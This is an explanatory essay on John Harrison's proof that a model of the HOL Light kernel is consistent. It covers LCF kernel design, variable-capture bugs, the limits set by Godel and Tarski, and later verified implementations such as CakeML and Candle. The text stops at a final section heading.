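# John Harrison's "Towards self-verification of HOL Light" and the question of who checks a proof checker

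## Why a proof checker needs checking, and how HOL Light is built

HOL Light is a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of the formal proofs that people or other programs build in it. Its author, John Harrison, worked at Intel in the 2000s and used it there to verify floating-point algorithms for division, square roots and similar operations. In 2006 he used HOL Light to prove, under conditions that theorems of Gödel and Tarski make necessary, that a detailed model of HOL Light's own core allows no contradiction.

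In *Towards self-verification of HOL Light*, Harrison responds to an obvious objection to computer-checked mathematics, which is why anyone should believe that such proofs are more reliable than human ones. The checking program is itself software and may have bugs, so he asked, "Who checks the checker?" He was not much worried about hardware, since computers are mechanically infallible for most practical purposes.

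A formal proof is written in an artificial language that permits only a fixed set of steps, so checking it is mechanical. One reason to use formal proofs is that errors in informal ones can go unnoticed. As Harrison recalled in *Formal Proof*, mathematicians accepted Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem for a decade before anyone found the flaw, and a book from the 1930s filled 130 pages with errors by major mathematicians up to 1900. Correctness proofs for hardware and software tend to be messier still, and the people who write them often have no training as mathematicians. For machine checking to be an improvement, users need some reason to trust the program that does it.

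### Reducing the code that users must trust

Proof assistants are large programs that include search procedures, simplifiers, parsers and libraries, and nobody can inspect all of that code and be confident it is correct. They are therefore usually designed so that only bugs in a small part of the code can make them accept an invalid proof. There are two established ways of doing this.

One is the de Bruijn criterion, named after N. G. de Bruijn, the Dutch mathematician who designed the proof-checking program Automath in 1968. A proof assistant meets the criterion if it can write out a complete proof in elementary steps, which a much simpler program can check independently. Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, distinguishes the script that a user writes, which may call on elaborate automatic methods, from the low-level proof it produces. The independent checker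 does not use the script, so a sceptic can write their own checker and need trust only that program and the logic itself.

A short checker is useful because a person can read it even when no one could read the proof. In *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, Pollack (1997) based his account of belief on the reader understanding the checking mechanism instead of the proof. He also reported a remark by J Moore about NQTHM, a prover without a small checker. Moore said that until Natarajan Shankar used NQTHM to prove Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a doubter would have done better to read all the proofs than to read NQTHM's code, because the code was longer.

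The other way is the LCF approach, which began as a response to a shortage of memory. Robin Milner's Stanford LCF, a proof assistant of 1972, stored whole proofs, and these filled the memory of a machine that could address little more than a megabyte. For its successor, Edinburgh LCF, Milner decided to keep only the theorems and discard the proof steps once the program had performed them. To stop anyone from simply declaring a theorem, he made "theorem" an abstract type in the programming language ML. Only functions in one small part of the program, the kernel, can create values of that type, and each of those functions carries out a rule of the logic. All other code must call them to produce a theorem. Operating systems similarly reserve dangerous operations for their own kernels.

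Whether the LCF approach also meets the de Bruijn criterion depends partly on how the criterion is defined. Paulson treats the two as alternatives, since an LCF system produces no certificate for an outsider to check. Harrison saw less conflict between them. In his view, the proof does exist in an LCF system, but only briefly, and the kernel checks it as it is created. He added that programmers can easily make the kernel record its steps for a separate checker. The practical difference is that the user of an LCF system relies on the programming language's type system as well as the kernel, because only the type system prevents other code from forging a theorem.

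### The HOL Light kernel

HOL Light takes the LCF approach to an extreme. Its kernel is about 400 lines of OCaml, a dialect of ML, and everything else, including arithmetic, reduces to the operations the kernel provides.

The kernel implements higher-order logic, a typed logic in which one can quantify over functions and predicates as well as individual objects. Types rule out nonsense that ordinary set theory permits. Hales, in an article also titled *Formal Proof*, quotes de Bruijn's example that in set theory one may legitimately ask whether the union of the cosine function and the number *e* contains a finite geometry. In HOL Light the union operator requires two arguments of the same type, so the system rejects the question. The two basic types are bool, for the truth values, and ind, for an infinite collection of "individuals". For any types σ and τ there is also a type σ → τ of functions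 from σ to τ. Type variables such as α stand for any type, so a single theorem about equality can apply to truth values, numbers and functions.

Terms are the expressions of the logic. A term is a variable, a constant, the application of a function to an argument, or an abstraction λx. t, which is the function that takes x to t. Inside an abstraction the variable x is *bound*, and a variable that no λ binds is *free*. A variable in HOL Light consists of a name and a type, so x:bool and x:α are different variables. Formulas are terms of type bool. A theorem has the form Γ ⊢ p, which means that the formula p follows from the set of assumptions Γ.

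The kernel has ten inference rules, among them these:

- TRANS: from Γ ⊢ s = t and Δ ⊢ t = u, infer Γ ∪ Δ ⊢ s = u.
- EQ_MP: from Γ ⊢ p = q and Δ ⊢ p, infer Γ ∪ Δ ⊢ q.
- INST_TYPE: from a theorem that contains type variables, infer the same theorem with particular types in their place.

Another rule, BETA, states that ⊢ (λx. t) x = t, and INST substitutes terms for free variables. The remaining five are just as elementary. They state that everything equals itself, that equal functions give equal results on equal arguments, that one may put the same λ in front of both sides of an equation (provided its variable is not free in the assumptions), that p follows from the assumption p, and that two formulas are equal if each follows from the other. Each rule is a function in the program. *HOL Light*, Harrison's overview of the system, shows that a user with two suitable theorems stored as th1 and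 th2 gets the third by calling TRANS th1 th2.

None of these rules uses "and", "not" or "for all", which HOL Light defines from equality. "True" abbreviates the equation (λp. p) = (λp. p), which holds because everything equals itself, and "False" abbreviates ∀p. p, the claim that every proposition holds. The definition of "p and q" amounts to the claim that every function of two arguments gives the same result for (p, q) as for (True, True).

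Three mathematical axioms complete the logic. The axiom of extensionality makes two functions equal if they give the same value for every argument. The axiom of choice ensures that a built-in operator ε picks an object satisfying a given property whenever there is one. The axiom of infinity provides a function from ind to ind that is one-to-one but does not reach every element, which is possible only if ind is infinite. Users can extend the system through two definitional principles. One introduces a new constant c with the theorem ⊢ c = t, and the other introduces a new type that matches a non-empty part of an existing type. Both carry conditions, because a careless definition can make the logic unsound.

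This design limits the harm from mistakes in tools such as REAL_ARITH, which proves facts about real numbers automatically. Given the claim that |(a + b) − c| < d + e whenever |c − a| < e and |b| ≤ d, REAL_ARITH returns the theorem at once. Its code is several dozen pages long. A mistake in that code may make the tool fail or return a different theorem from the one the user wanted, but any theorem it returns will still be derived by the ten rules.

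### Soundness and consistency

One might want to prove two things about such a kernel: that its logic is sound and that it is consistent. Both involve models. A model is an interpretation of the logic that assigns a non-empty set to each type and a suitable object to each constant, so that the axioms are true. A logic is *sound* if every provable statement is true in every model. It is *consistent* if at least one statement has no proof. This definition is enough to rule out contradictions because False is defined as ∀p. p, so any statement can be proved from it by substituting that statement for p.

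A sound logic that has a model is also consistent, since False is not true in any model. But a consistent logic can still be unsound, so consistency excludes the worst failure without giving users of the theorems the soundness they need. For example, HOL Light's logic without the axiom of infinity allows the type ind to be interpreted as any non-empty set, even one with a single element. Suppose a faulty kernel for this logic also accepted the theorem ⊢ x = y for any x and y of type ind. No contradiction would follow, because the new theorem and all the others are true when ind has one element. The kernel would still be unsound, because the new theorem is false in every model where ind has two or more elements. With the axiom of infinity restored, the same fault would produce a contradiction.

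### How a small kernel can still go wrong

Even a few hundred lines of code can hide an error. In his conference slides for *Towards self-verification of HOL Light*, Harrison (2006) pointed to kernel code that he considered subtle, in particular the renaming of variables when the program substitutes terms or instantiates types. Type instantiation, the operation behind INST_TYPE, resembles plain search and replace, but implementing it that way makes the logic inconsistent.

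In the term λx:bool. x:α, the two variables differ in type, so the λ does not bind the second x. The term is therefore a constant function that returns x:α. The following derivation uses a variable y of type bool.

1. BETA and INST give ⊢ (λx:bool. x:α) y = x:α. This is correct.
2. Careless instantiation replaces α by bool and changes nothing else. The result is ⊢ (λx:bool. x:bool) y = x:bool. The inner x has now become the very variable that the λ binds. Logicians call this variable capture, and here it has turned a constant function into the identity function.
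3. The identity function applied to y gives y, so BETA and INST also yield ⊢ (λx:bool. x:bool) y = y.
4. The same expression now equals both y and x, and hence ⊢ y = x, where x and y are arbitrary truth values.
5. INST puts True for y and False for x, giving ⊢ True = False. Since True is a theorem, EQ_MP delivers False, and with it every other statement.

Only the second step is invalid. The fix is to rename the bound variable before it can capture anything, so that the instantiated function becomes λx′:bool. x:bool, which is still constant. Step 2 then yields only the harmless equation (λx′:bool. x:bool) y = x:bool.

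HOL Light determines when to rename bound variables by attempting the instantiation first. While processing a term, it keeps a list that pairs each bound variable with its instantiated form. Whenever it instantiates a variable, it checks the list to see whether a λ that did not bind the original would bind the result. If so, it raises an exception that names the clashing variable. The part of the computation responsible for that λ catches the exception, picks a new name that no free variable in the body will have after instantiation, and starts again on the renamed term. HOL Light's *inst.doc* (2023), the manual entry for this function, gives a numerical example of the same error, in which careless instantiation would turn a constant function with the value x + 1 into the function that adds one to its argument. According to the entry, users cannot type such a term directly into the parser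 and have to build it with a lower-level function, which may help explain how this kind of error could go unnoticed through much ordinary use.

### What had gone wrong by 2006, and whether it mattered

Harrison listed two kinds of error in earlier versions of HOL, the family of provers from which HOL Light descends. The first was in the logic, which accepted definitions of constants in which the defining expression contained type variables that the constant did not. The second was in the code, where functions failed to rename variables and so allowed capture. He wrote that almost all the implementation bugs in HOL systems had involved renaming. According to Harrison (1995), in *Metatheory and Reflection in Theorem Proving*, Joakim von Wright uncovered "a few errors and obscurities in the logical core" in 1994 just by writing down precisely what counts as a HOL proof. Kernel errors have continued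 to appear in other proof assistants. In July 2026, for example, Lean received a fix for a bug that let a malicious program get a proof of False accepted (Lean, 2026).

The most embarrassing case on Harrison's list was an announcement that a theorem prover had solved an open problem. The solution turned out to depend on a bug in the prover. He named neither the prover nor the problem, so the case shows that this can happen but gives little idea of how often.

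Specialists drew different conclusions from this record. On his slides, Harrison set out a "robust" view, headed "Who cares?", and a "hawkish" view, headed "We care". On the robust view, provers have bugs, but a bug is unlikely to produce an apparent proof of a result that somebody wants, and even the flakiest prover is far more reliable than most human hand proofs. Mistakes are more likely to lie in the specification, the formal statement of what the user set out to prove. Nothing is ever completely certain, on this view, and a "foundational death spiral" of checking the checkers adds little value.

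The hawkish reply is that the false proof shows unlikely errors can still happen. On this view, people who urge formal methods on everyone else should not develop their own tools casually, there should be no reasonable doubt about whether one has a formal proof, and pursuing perfection is worthwhile even if nobody attains it.

The robust view is probably right about where most errors lie. Paulson, too, regards wrong definitions and wrongly stated theorems as the most important concern, and verifying a kernel won't detect them. But this is an argument about priorities, and it is strongest when verifying the checker takes a lot of work. HOL Light's critical core came to 430 lines by the count on Harrison's slides, and he judged it feasible to verify completely.

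## What Harrison proved in 2006, and why Gödel and Tarski do not rule it out

Harrison wanted one proof to exclude three kinds of fault: an unsound logic, incorrectly formulated inference rules, and bugs in the code. He planned to define, in terms of sets, what the statements of higher-order logic mean, and then prove that the kernel's implementation of the rules produces only statements that are true under that definition. A prover with a stronger logic was the obvious choice for this, and Harrison mentioned Mizar, whose logic is a powerful set theory. He chose HOL Light because he knew it best. But using a logic to verify itself seems to conflict with theorems of Gödel and Tarski.

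### The objection and the two theorems

The objection has these steps:

1. A soundness proof for HOL has to define what it means for a statement of HOL to be true.
2. By Tarski's theorem on the undefinability of truth, no consistent logic that can express a certain amount of arithmetic can define truth for its own statements. HOL therefore cannot define truth for HOL.
3. A consistency proof might do without a notion of truth, since consistency concerns only which formulas have proofs.
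4. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, however, no such logic can prove its own consistency by any method, unless it is inconsistent and can prove everything.
5. HOL therefore cannot prove either its own soundness or its own consistency.

Harrison accepted both theorems and changed what he set out to prove. The objection concerns a case in which the *object logic*, the logic one reasons about, is the same as the *meta-logic*, the logic one reasons in. He made the two slightly different. With Con(L) as an abbreviation for "L is consistent", he proved:

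- HOL ⊢ Con(HOL − ∞). Ordinary HOL proves the consistency of HOL without its axiom of infinity.
- HOL + I ⊢ Con(HOL). HOL with an extra axiom I, which provides a larger universe of sets, proves the consistency of full HOL.

Harrison credited Rob Arthan, a specialist in the semantics of HOL, with pointing out that this kind of self-verification was possible. The slides for *Verifying the Verifier* (Harrison 2005) show that Harrison was already presenting both theorems in June 2005. In each theorem the meta-logic is stronger than the object logic, so Gödel's theorem does not rule out the proof. Tarski's theorem does not rule it out either, because the meta-logic has enough sets to interpret every type of the object logic and can use them to define truth for it.

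Leaving out the axiom of infinity makes little difference to the bugs that worried Harrison, because errors in renaming variables lead to a contradiction with or without it. The derivation of True = False from careless type instantiation, for example, does not use the axiom.

### Why infinity makes the difference

The axiom of infinity lets HOL construct a model of the weaker version that lacks it. In the weaker version, the type ind can be interpreted as a set with one element. If σ has m elements and τ has n, there are nᵐ functions from σ to τ, so every type built from bool and ind is then finite. For example, bool has 2 elements, bool → bool has 4, (bool → bool) → bool has 2⁴ = 16, and the type of functions from that to bool has 2¹⁶ = 65,536. These sizes have no upper limit, but any infinite set, such as the natural numbers, has room for all of the types, and the axiom gives HOL such a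 set.

With the axiom, ind must be infinite. A function from ind to bool amounts to a subset of ind, so ind → bool is as large as the power set of ind, the set of all its subsets. The type (ind → bool) → bool is as large as the power set of that, and so on. If ind has the size of the natural numbers, written ℵ₀, the sizes are ℵ₀, 2^ℵ₀, 2^(2^ℵ₀), …, each larger than the one before. A set large enough to hold all the types must exceed every size in this sequence.

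HOL can form each of these types separately, but the proof needs a single type with room for them all, because a function that assigns meanings to terms must return values of one type. HOL cannot prove that such a type exists. *HOL in HOL* (Benzmüller and Kirchner, 2026), which returns to Harrison's two results with the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, explains why. In the usual model of HOL, where ind is countable, every type is built from ind in finitely many steps, so its size stays below the limit of the sequence. The claim that such a type exists is therefore false in this model, and since HOL is sound, HOL cannot prove it.

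Axiom I supplies what is missing. In terms of cardinals, the numbers that measure the sizes of sets, it asserts that there is a cardinal ι such that

ℵ₀ < ι, and for every cardinal κ, if κ < ι then 2^κ < ι.

In other words, ι is larger than the set of natural numbers, and no set smaller than ι has a power set as large as ι. The second condition already holds for ℵ₀, because a finite set has a finite power set. Axiom I adds a larger cardinal with this property to the one HOL already has. Harrison could therefore use almost the same proof twice. For HOL without infinity, he took a finite set of individuals and a universe the size of the natural numbers, and proved that the universe had the required property. For full HOL, he assumed an infinite set of individuals and a larger universe with the same property. The rest of the proof used only that property.

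Set theorists have little reason to object to axiom I, because it is a theorem of Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF), the standard foundation of mathematics. One can take ι to be the size of the set V_{ω+ω}, which is built by starting from the empty set, taking power sets repeatedly, forming the union of all the finite stages, and then repeating the process from that union. Harrison wrote that there was "nothing dubious or recherché" about the axiom. In *Developments in Formal Proofs* (2014), Hales described Harrison's system as HOL Light "extended by a large cardinal", which could mislead, since set theorists usually keep that term for cardinals that ZF cannot prove to exist. His earlier description in *Mathematics in the Age of the Turing Machine* (2013), "a strengthened axiom of infinity", fits better.

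### Syntax, sets and meanings

To load the proof, Debian's *make.ml* (2013) loads a library on cardinals and then three parts: the syntax of HOL, the hierarchy of sets, and the semantics.

Harrison represented the syntax of the object logic, its types and terms, as data. A type is a type variable, Bool, Ind, or Fun applied to two types, so bool → bool becomes the value Fun Bool Bool. A term is a variable with its name and type, the equality constant, the choice constant (the ε operator), an application, or an abstraction. These definitions allow meaningless terms, such as a truth value applied to a number. The real kernel uses an abstract type to prevent users from building such terms. The model instead uses a separate relation to determine which terms have a type, and many of the theorems apply only to those.

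Provability is an *inductive* relation, the smallest relation that satisfies a list of clauses, one for each of the ten rules. The clause for TRANS, for example, makes l = r provable from the combined assumptions whenever l = m₁ and m₂ = r are provable and m₁ and m₂ differ at most in the names of their bound variables. Most of the functions in these clauses, such as the one that combines two lists of assumptions, are close transcriptions of the kernel's OCaml code.

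The hierarchy of sets starts from a two-element set for bool and a set of individuals for ind. Harrison arranged the other sets in levels above these, using only the property of cardinals described above. He kept the levels separate, so each has its own empty set and, unusually for a set theory, two sets with the same members are not always equal. Kumar, Arthan and colleagues, who extend Harrison's work in *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*, write that he needed the levels because he wanted to assume only the size of the universe. Size alone does not distinguish a set built as a power set from one built as a set of pairs.

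The semantics then gives every type and term a meaning in this hierarchy. It depends on two assignments: T gives each type variable a non-empty set, and S gives each term variable an element of the set for its type. The meaning of a function type is the set of all functions between the sets for its two parts. For terms, the rules are as follows:

- A variable means whatever S assigns to it.
- An application f x means the result of applying the meaning of f to the meaning of x.
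- An abstraction λx. t means the function that takes each element a to the meaning of t when S assigns a to x.
- The equality constant means the function that tests whether two elements are the same.
- The choice constant means a function that picks an element with a given property if there is one, and otherwise any element of the type.

Harrison used these meanings to define when a formula follows from others. The assumptions Γ *entail* p, written Γ ⊨ p, if all the formulas are of type bool and p is true under every S and T that make all of Γ true. Entailment therefore depends on truth, whereas Γ ⊢ p means that p can be derived from Γ using the rules.

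### Modelling type instantiation

The kernel function that instantiates types was the hardest to model. The OCaml code raises an exception when a λ would capture a variable, but HOL functions cannot raise exceptions, because each has a value for every argument. Harrison therefore made the modelled function return either Result t, where t is the instantiated term, or Clash v, where v is the variable that would be captured. If a recursive call on part of an application returns a Clash, the function returns it unchanged. It does the same for an abstraction unless v is the abstraction's own bound variable after instantiation, in which case it renames the bound variable and tries again.

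Suppose we substitute bool for α in λx:bool. x:α. Instantiating the inner variable returns Clash x:bool. Because x:bool is the variable bound by the abstraction, the algorithm renames the bound variable to x′ and repeats the instantiation, which now returns Result (λx′:bool. x:bool) without a clash.

Harrison also had to prove that this process always ends. Recursive functions usually terminate because each call works on a smaller term, but here the second attempt works on a term of the same size. He argued that the new name prevents the same clash from happening again at that point.

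The main lemma about this function states what instantiation does to the meaning of a term. Let t be a well-typed term and let inst(t) be the result of replacing its type variables by particular types. Then

the meaning of inst(t) under S and T = the meaning of t under S′ and T′.

Here T′ assigns to each type variable the set that T gives to the type replacing it, and S′ assigns to each variable of t the value that S gives to the variable with its type instantiated. Instantiating the types in a term and then finding its meaning therefore gives the same result as finding the meaning of the original term under the changed assignments. Plain search and replace would violate the lemma, because it changes the meaning of λx:bool. x:α.

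Kumar and colleagues counted 377 lines of proof script for the central part of Harrison's lemma, which combined reasoning about name clashes with reasoning about meaning. They separated the two by translating terms into a notation that replaces the names of bound variables with numbers. Their corresponding lemma took 47 lines, plus 166 for two lemmas about name clashes. By his 2005 talk, Harrison had got far enough with his proof to feel "quite confident that there are no more variable renaming bugs".

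### From soundness to consistency

The soundness theorem is that Γ ⊢ p implies Γ ⊨ p, for all Γ and p. Harrison proved it by induction over the ten rules. He showed that each rule, when applied to theorems that are true whenever their assumptions are, produces another such theorem. Since every proof consists of finitely many applications of the rules, everything provable is true whenever its assumptions are.

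Some cases follow directly from the definitions. For TRANS, if l and m₁ have the same meaning, and so do m₂ and r, then l and r have the same meaning, provided that renaming bound variables never changes what a term means, which Harrison proved as a separate lemma. The rule that puts the same λx in front of both sides of an equation s = t requires that x not be free in the assumptions. The assumptions then stay true as x varies, so s and t agree for every value of x, and λx. s and λx. t are the same function. For INST_TYPE, the lemma on instantiation shows that the new theorem under S and T has the same meaning as the old one under S′ and T′. Since the old theorem holds under all assignments, the new one does too.

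To prove consistency, it is now enough to find one formula that has no proof. One such formula is x = y, where x and y are different variables of type bool. It is false when x is true and y is false, so it does not hold under every assignment, and by soundness it has no proof. Kumar and colleagues used this formula in their own consistency proof. Careless type instantiation would have made the same formula provable.

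The ten clauses do not include HOL Light's three axioms, and the header of the file that Debian distributes describes the result as a consistency proof of "pure HOL", with no axioms or definitions. A proof that covers the axioms must also show that they are true in the model. Extensionality holds because the model treats functions as sets of pairs, and choice holds because the model interprets ε as a choice function. The axiom of infinity holds only if the set of individuals is infinite. According to Harrison, showing this is the one extra step at the end of the proof for full HOL.

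Others had done parts of this before. In 1994 von Wright defined HOL proofs inside HOL itself, but he gave no semantics. William McCune and Olga Shumsky verified a proof checker for first-order logic, which can quantify only over individual objects, and in 2005 Tom Ridge verified a simple automatic prover for the same logic. Harrison believed he was the first to verify something close to the implementation of a "real" theorem prover against a semantic model.

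### What Gödel's theorem leaves open

Harrison avoided the objection by using two different logics. Kumar and colleagues, including Arthan, replied that the objection is in any case mistaken about soundness. Gödel's theorem concerns consistency. A rule is sound if its conclusion is true in every model in which its premises are true, and one can prove this without knowing whether any model exists. They compared their work to proving the soundness of first-order logic inside a set theory itself formulated in first-order logic, which textbooks do without controversy. Tarski's theorem does not prevent this either, because it rules out defining truth for the whole of HOL in HOL, but not defining truth in a given universe of sets.

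This reply removes much of the mystery, but soundness in this sense does not guarantee consistency. If HOL had no models, every rule would be sound, including one that proved False. Excluding that possibility requires a model, which for full HOL again requires something like axiom I.

Paulson went further in *A Mechanised Proof of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems using Nominal Isabelle* (2021). He found Harrison's remarks on Gödel "potentially misleading" and blamed them for the mistaken belief that nobody can verify a proof checker in its own logic. In his view, most consistency proofs more or less assume their conclusion, since they have to use a stronger system than the one they prove consistent. He recommended that logicians worry about whether the calculus is consistent and that the builders of provers show that their code implements the calculus correctly, a task on which Gödel's theorem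 has no bearing.

Paulson is right that Harrison's theorems will not reassure anyone who doubts higher-order logic itself, because the proofs use all of that logic and, in one case, more. But they can reassure someone who accepts the logic and doubts the code. Harrison chose not to check the code only against a written calculus, because even an abstract definition of substitution that avoids capture is fairly complicated, so the calculus could contain the same kind of mistake as the code. The lemma on type instantiation compares the code with the meaning of the term, which is simpler. He accepted that an abstract calculus might be useful as an intermediate step between the code and the meaning.

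### Where the boundary lies

Harrison's two theorems leave open which additions to the object logic require a stronger meta-logic. Benzmüller and Kirchner answered this in November 2026 by comparing two ways of saying that there are infinitely many individuals. The first is an infinite list of sentences, "there are at least n individuals" for every n. The second is the Dedekind axiom, the single sentence "some one-to-one function from individuals to individuals misses at least one individual." HOL Light uses the Dedekind axiom as its axiom of infinity.

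Isabelle/HOL, whose own logic includes an axiom of infinity, can prove without further axioms that the whole list of sentences is consistent. Any proof of a contradiction would use only finitely many of them, so there would be a largest n among those used. A model with n individuals makes all of these sentences true, so they cannot lead to a contradiction, and the argument does not need an infinite model.

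It does not work for the Dedekind axiom, which is false in every finite model. The axiom is strictly stronger than the list. If f is one-to-one and never reaches c, then c, f(c), f(f(c)) and so on are all different, so the axiom implies every sentence on the list. The sentences do not imply the axiom, because a proof would use only finitely many of them, and those are true and the axiom false in some finite model. The dividing line is therefore whether a sentence has a finite model.

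To prove the Dedekind axiom consistent, Benzmüller and Kirchner added a universe of sets modelled on Harrison's axiom I. They also argued that some addition is unavoidable when the object logic has both infinity and choice. Such a logic can reproduce the core of Isabelle/HOL's own logic, so proving it consistent in plain Isabelle/HOL would amount to the kind of self-consistency proof that Gödel's theorem rules out. They did not check this argument by machine, and they did not make the same claim for infinity without choice. The universe is modest by the standards of set theory, and they proved that the set for each type in their model lies within finitely many power-set steps of the natural numbers.

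Their object logic differs from HOL Light's in having no type variables and no ε operator. In place of ε it has an operator that picks out the only object with a given property, and they added choice as separate axioms. Neither their consistency result nor Harrison's therefore covers the other. They also studied a calculus rather than a prover's code, and they represented bound variables by numbers, so their proofs never have to rename one.

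## From a model of the logic to a verified program

Harrison's 2006 proof was about a model of the HOL Light kernel, a set of functions he wrote inside HOL to imitate the OCaml code. A proof about the logic alone would show that the rules are sound, but not that any code follows them. Harrison's proof comes closer to the running program but does not verify it, because the model may differ from the code and OCaml may let users do things that the model ignores. Harrison called the model "imperfect but quite detailed".

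### What the 2006 model left out

The model's largest omission was the two definitional principles. It also had a fixed vocabulary, whereas the real kernel keeps a *signature*, a list of existing types and constants that grows as users make definitions.

The other gaps come from differences between functions in HOL and programs in OCaml:

- A HOL function has a value for every argument, but an OCaml program may run forever. This gap matters least for soundness, since a program that never finishes never returns a false theorem.
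- OCaml code can test whether two terms occupy the same place in memory and, if they do, skip a full comparison. HOL has no memory addresses, so the model cannot describe this shortcut, known as pointer equality.
- OCaml at the time allowed programs to overwrite the characters of an existing string. The names of constants are strings, so a program could change a name inside a finished theorem, and with it what the theorem states, without calling the kernel.

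Myreen, Owens and Kumar (2013), in *Steps Towards Verified Implementations of HOL Light*, gave mutable strings as one reason for not verifying the existing OCaml program. Another was Obj.magic, an OCaml function that makes the compiler treat a value of one type as if it had another. A user can use it to bypass the type system that protects theorems. They decided instead to build a new version of the kernel in CakeML, a dialect of ML that they and others were designing to be easy to reason about formally.

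### How a definition can make the logic inconsistent

In 2006 Harrison thought that adding definitions to his proof "seems straightforward enough". A definition only names an expression that already exists, yet early versions of HOL accepted some definitions that lead to a contradiction. For example, suppose the kernel allows a constant c that means "any two elements of α are equal". Then c is true when α is unit, a type with exactly one element, and false when α is a type with two elements, so the kernel can prove that c is both true and false.

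1. The definition gives ⊢ c = (∀x y:α. x = y). The constant c has type bool, which does not mention α.
2. INST_TYPE replaces α by unit. Any two elements of unit are equal, so the right-hand side is true and ⊢ c = True.
3. INST_TYPE replaces α by bool in the original definition. True and False are different, so the right-hand side is false and ⊢ c = False.
4. Hence ⊢ True = False.

Both uses of INST_TYPE are correct. The fault is in the definition, which makes a single constant c stand for a family of statements, some true and some false. The kernel therefore requires every type variable in the defining expression to appear in the constant's type. A constant of type α → bool would meet this requirement. Its versions for unit and bool have different types, so the logic treats them as different constants.

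A user defines a new type by giving a property that picks out part of an existing type. The kernel also requires a theorem that at least one element has the property, because otherwise the new type could be empty, and the rest of the logic depends on every type having an element.

### Adding definitions to the proof

Myreen and colleagues began by adding definitions to Harrison's inference rules, without yet proving the extended rules sound. They worked in HOL4 and transferred Harrison's development there with OpenTheory, a set of tools for replaying the primitive steps of one prover's proofs in another.

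Kumar, Arthan and colleagues gave the soundness proof a year later in *HOL with Definitions* (2014). They used Freek Wiedijk's variant of the logic, in which every constant contains its own definition. This removes the need for a signature, but types and terms then contain each other, which complicates the semantics. In the 2016 journal version, Kumar and colleagues replaced these embedded definitions with a *context*, a list of everything the user has introduced so far. Each theorem holds relative to a context.

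They called an addition to the context sound if every model of the old context can be extended to a model of the new one without changing the meaning of anything already there. For a type definition, the extended model interprets the new type as the set of elements that have the chosen property. They proved that every kind of addition is sound except a new axiom, so no sequence of definitions can introduce a contradiction into a context that has a model. Users can assert anything as an axiom, so HOL Light's own three axioms needed separate proofs.

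Their kernel also has a more general rule for constants, which Arthan designed. Suppose a user has proved x > 3 from the assumption x = 5. The rule of constant specification introduces a constant c with the single theorem ⊢ c > 3. A suitable value exists, namely 5, but nobody can later prove c = 5, and c may have any value above 3 in a model. An ordinary definition is the special case in which the user proves x = t from the assumption x = t. Earlier HOL systems had a similar rule that started from a theorem of the form "there exists an x such that …", so it required a prior definition of "there exists". The new rule needs only equality, and it keeps the condition on type variables that excludes the faulty definition of c discussed earlier.

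For full HOL, Harrison had added axiom I to his prover's logic to obtain the sets his proof needed. Kumar and colleagues instead defined what it means for a membership relation to satisfy the usual axioms of Zermelo's set theory, apart from infinity, and proved theorems of the form "if such a relation exists, then …". The consistency theorem for full HOL also assumes that some set is infinite. This approach leaves HOL4's logic unchanged and makes the assumptions explicit in each theorem.

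They built an example from the natural numbers to check that the first condition can be met. The number n is a member of m if digit n of m in binary, counting from zero at the right, is 1. So 5, which is 101 in binary, is the set {0, 2}. Every set in this example is finite, which is enough for HOL without its axiom of infinity. They could not expect to construct an example with an infinite set in HOL4, because of Gödel's theorem.

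When Kumar and colleagues wrote out the semantics of HOL with proofs, they found several errors in an earlier formal specification. The developers of ProofPower, another prover for higher-order logic, had written that specification in the early 1990s but had not carried out formal proofs about it. The errors have since been corrected.

Kumar and colleagues replaced the names of bound variables with numbers in their proof about type instantiation, but their kernel still uses names. A kernel that used numbers would have needed a verified translation for its users.

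### One rule from the logic to the code

The 2016 proof links the meaning of HOL to CakeML code through several layers. ASSUME, the rule that p follows from the assumption p, is simple enough to follow through all of them:

1. *Inference rule.* If p has type bool and uses only types and constants from the context, then {p} ⊢ p. The soundness proof shows that this is true in every model of the context.
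2. *Function in HOL4.* Kumar and colleagues rewrote each OCaml kernel function by hand as a function in HOL. It takes the kernel's current state as an extra argument and returns the new state together with a result or an error, so it can imitate OCaml's exceptions and changing variables. The function for ASSUME works out the type of p and returns the theorem if the type is bool, and otherwise an error. They proved that it leaves the state unchanged and that any theorem it returns is one the inference rule allows.
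3. *CakeML code.* A tool by Myreen and Owens translates the HOL function into a CakeML program that makes the same test and raises an ordinary exception if it fails.
4. *Certificate theorem.* For each translation the tool also proves, in HOL4, that the CakeML program terminates and gives the same result as the HOL function. The proof uses CakeML's formal semantics, a mathematical definition of what every program in the language does.

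Together these steps show that any theorem the CakeML version of ASSUME returns is true in every model of its context, assuming suitable sets exist. The same holds for the other kernel functions.

The manual translation from OCaml to HOL is the only step without a proof. A mistake there could make the CakeML kernel behave differently from HOL Light's, but could not make it unsound, because the later proofs are about the translated functions. For the same reason, the proof does not verify the OCaml version of HOL Light.

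### Candle

The 2016 result covered the kernel functions but not the prover around them. An LCF prover is safe only if no code outside the kernel can create a theorem, and users constantly add code because they write their proofs as programs. The language they write in is also far more complicated than the kernel. In *Candle*, Abrahamsson, Myreen and colleagues (2022) dealt with both problems by building a clone of HOL Light on CakeML and proving it sound down to its machine code. Abrahamsson and colleagues (2025) published an extended version of the paper.

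The team first proved that user code cannot forge theorems. *A Verified Theorem Prover for Higher-Order Logic* (Abrahamsson, 2022) explains the argument. A program state is good if every HOL type, term and theorem in it is valid in the current context. The state is good when the user's first command runs, and each step of execution keeps it good. Most steps only copy such values or pass them around. Calls to kernel functions are harder to handle, but the team could use the 2016 proofs for them. The argument requires that user code never builds a theorem directly from its parts, and Candle does not run code that would do so.

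CakeML's semantics complicated this proof because it contains almost no information about types. For instance, it does not guarantee that the argument of ASSUME is a term. The team added a small test to the code, which fails on anything other than a term and otherwise has no effect on the result. The compiler removes the test because it does nothing useful, so it does not slow Candle down.

The next step was the read-eval-print loop, which reads a command, runs it, prints the result and waits for the next one. Candle compiles each command to machine code on the spot and jumps to that code. The team proved that this loop is safe, meaning that it never reaches a point where CakeML's semantics leaves the next step undefined. They wrote the proof by hand in HOL4 because the instruction that runs new code falls outside CakeML's type system, so the type checker could not establish safety. They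 did not prove that the loop reads or displays formulas correctly. Soundness does not require it, and users can replace the parser and the printer.

The last step was to extend these results to machine code. The team ran the CakeML compiler on Candle inside the logic of HOL4, which produced a theorem that gives the exact machine code. The compiler's correctness theorem implies that this code can only behave in ways the source program allows, except that it may stop early if it runs out of a resource such as memory.

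### What the final theorem says

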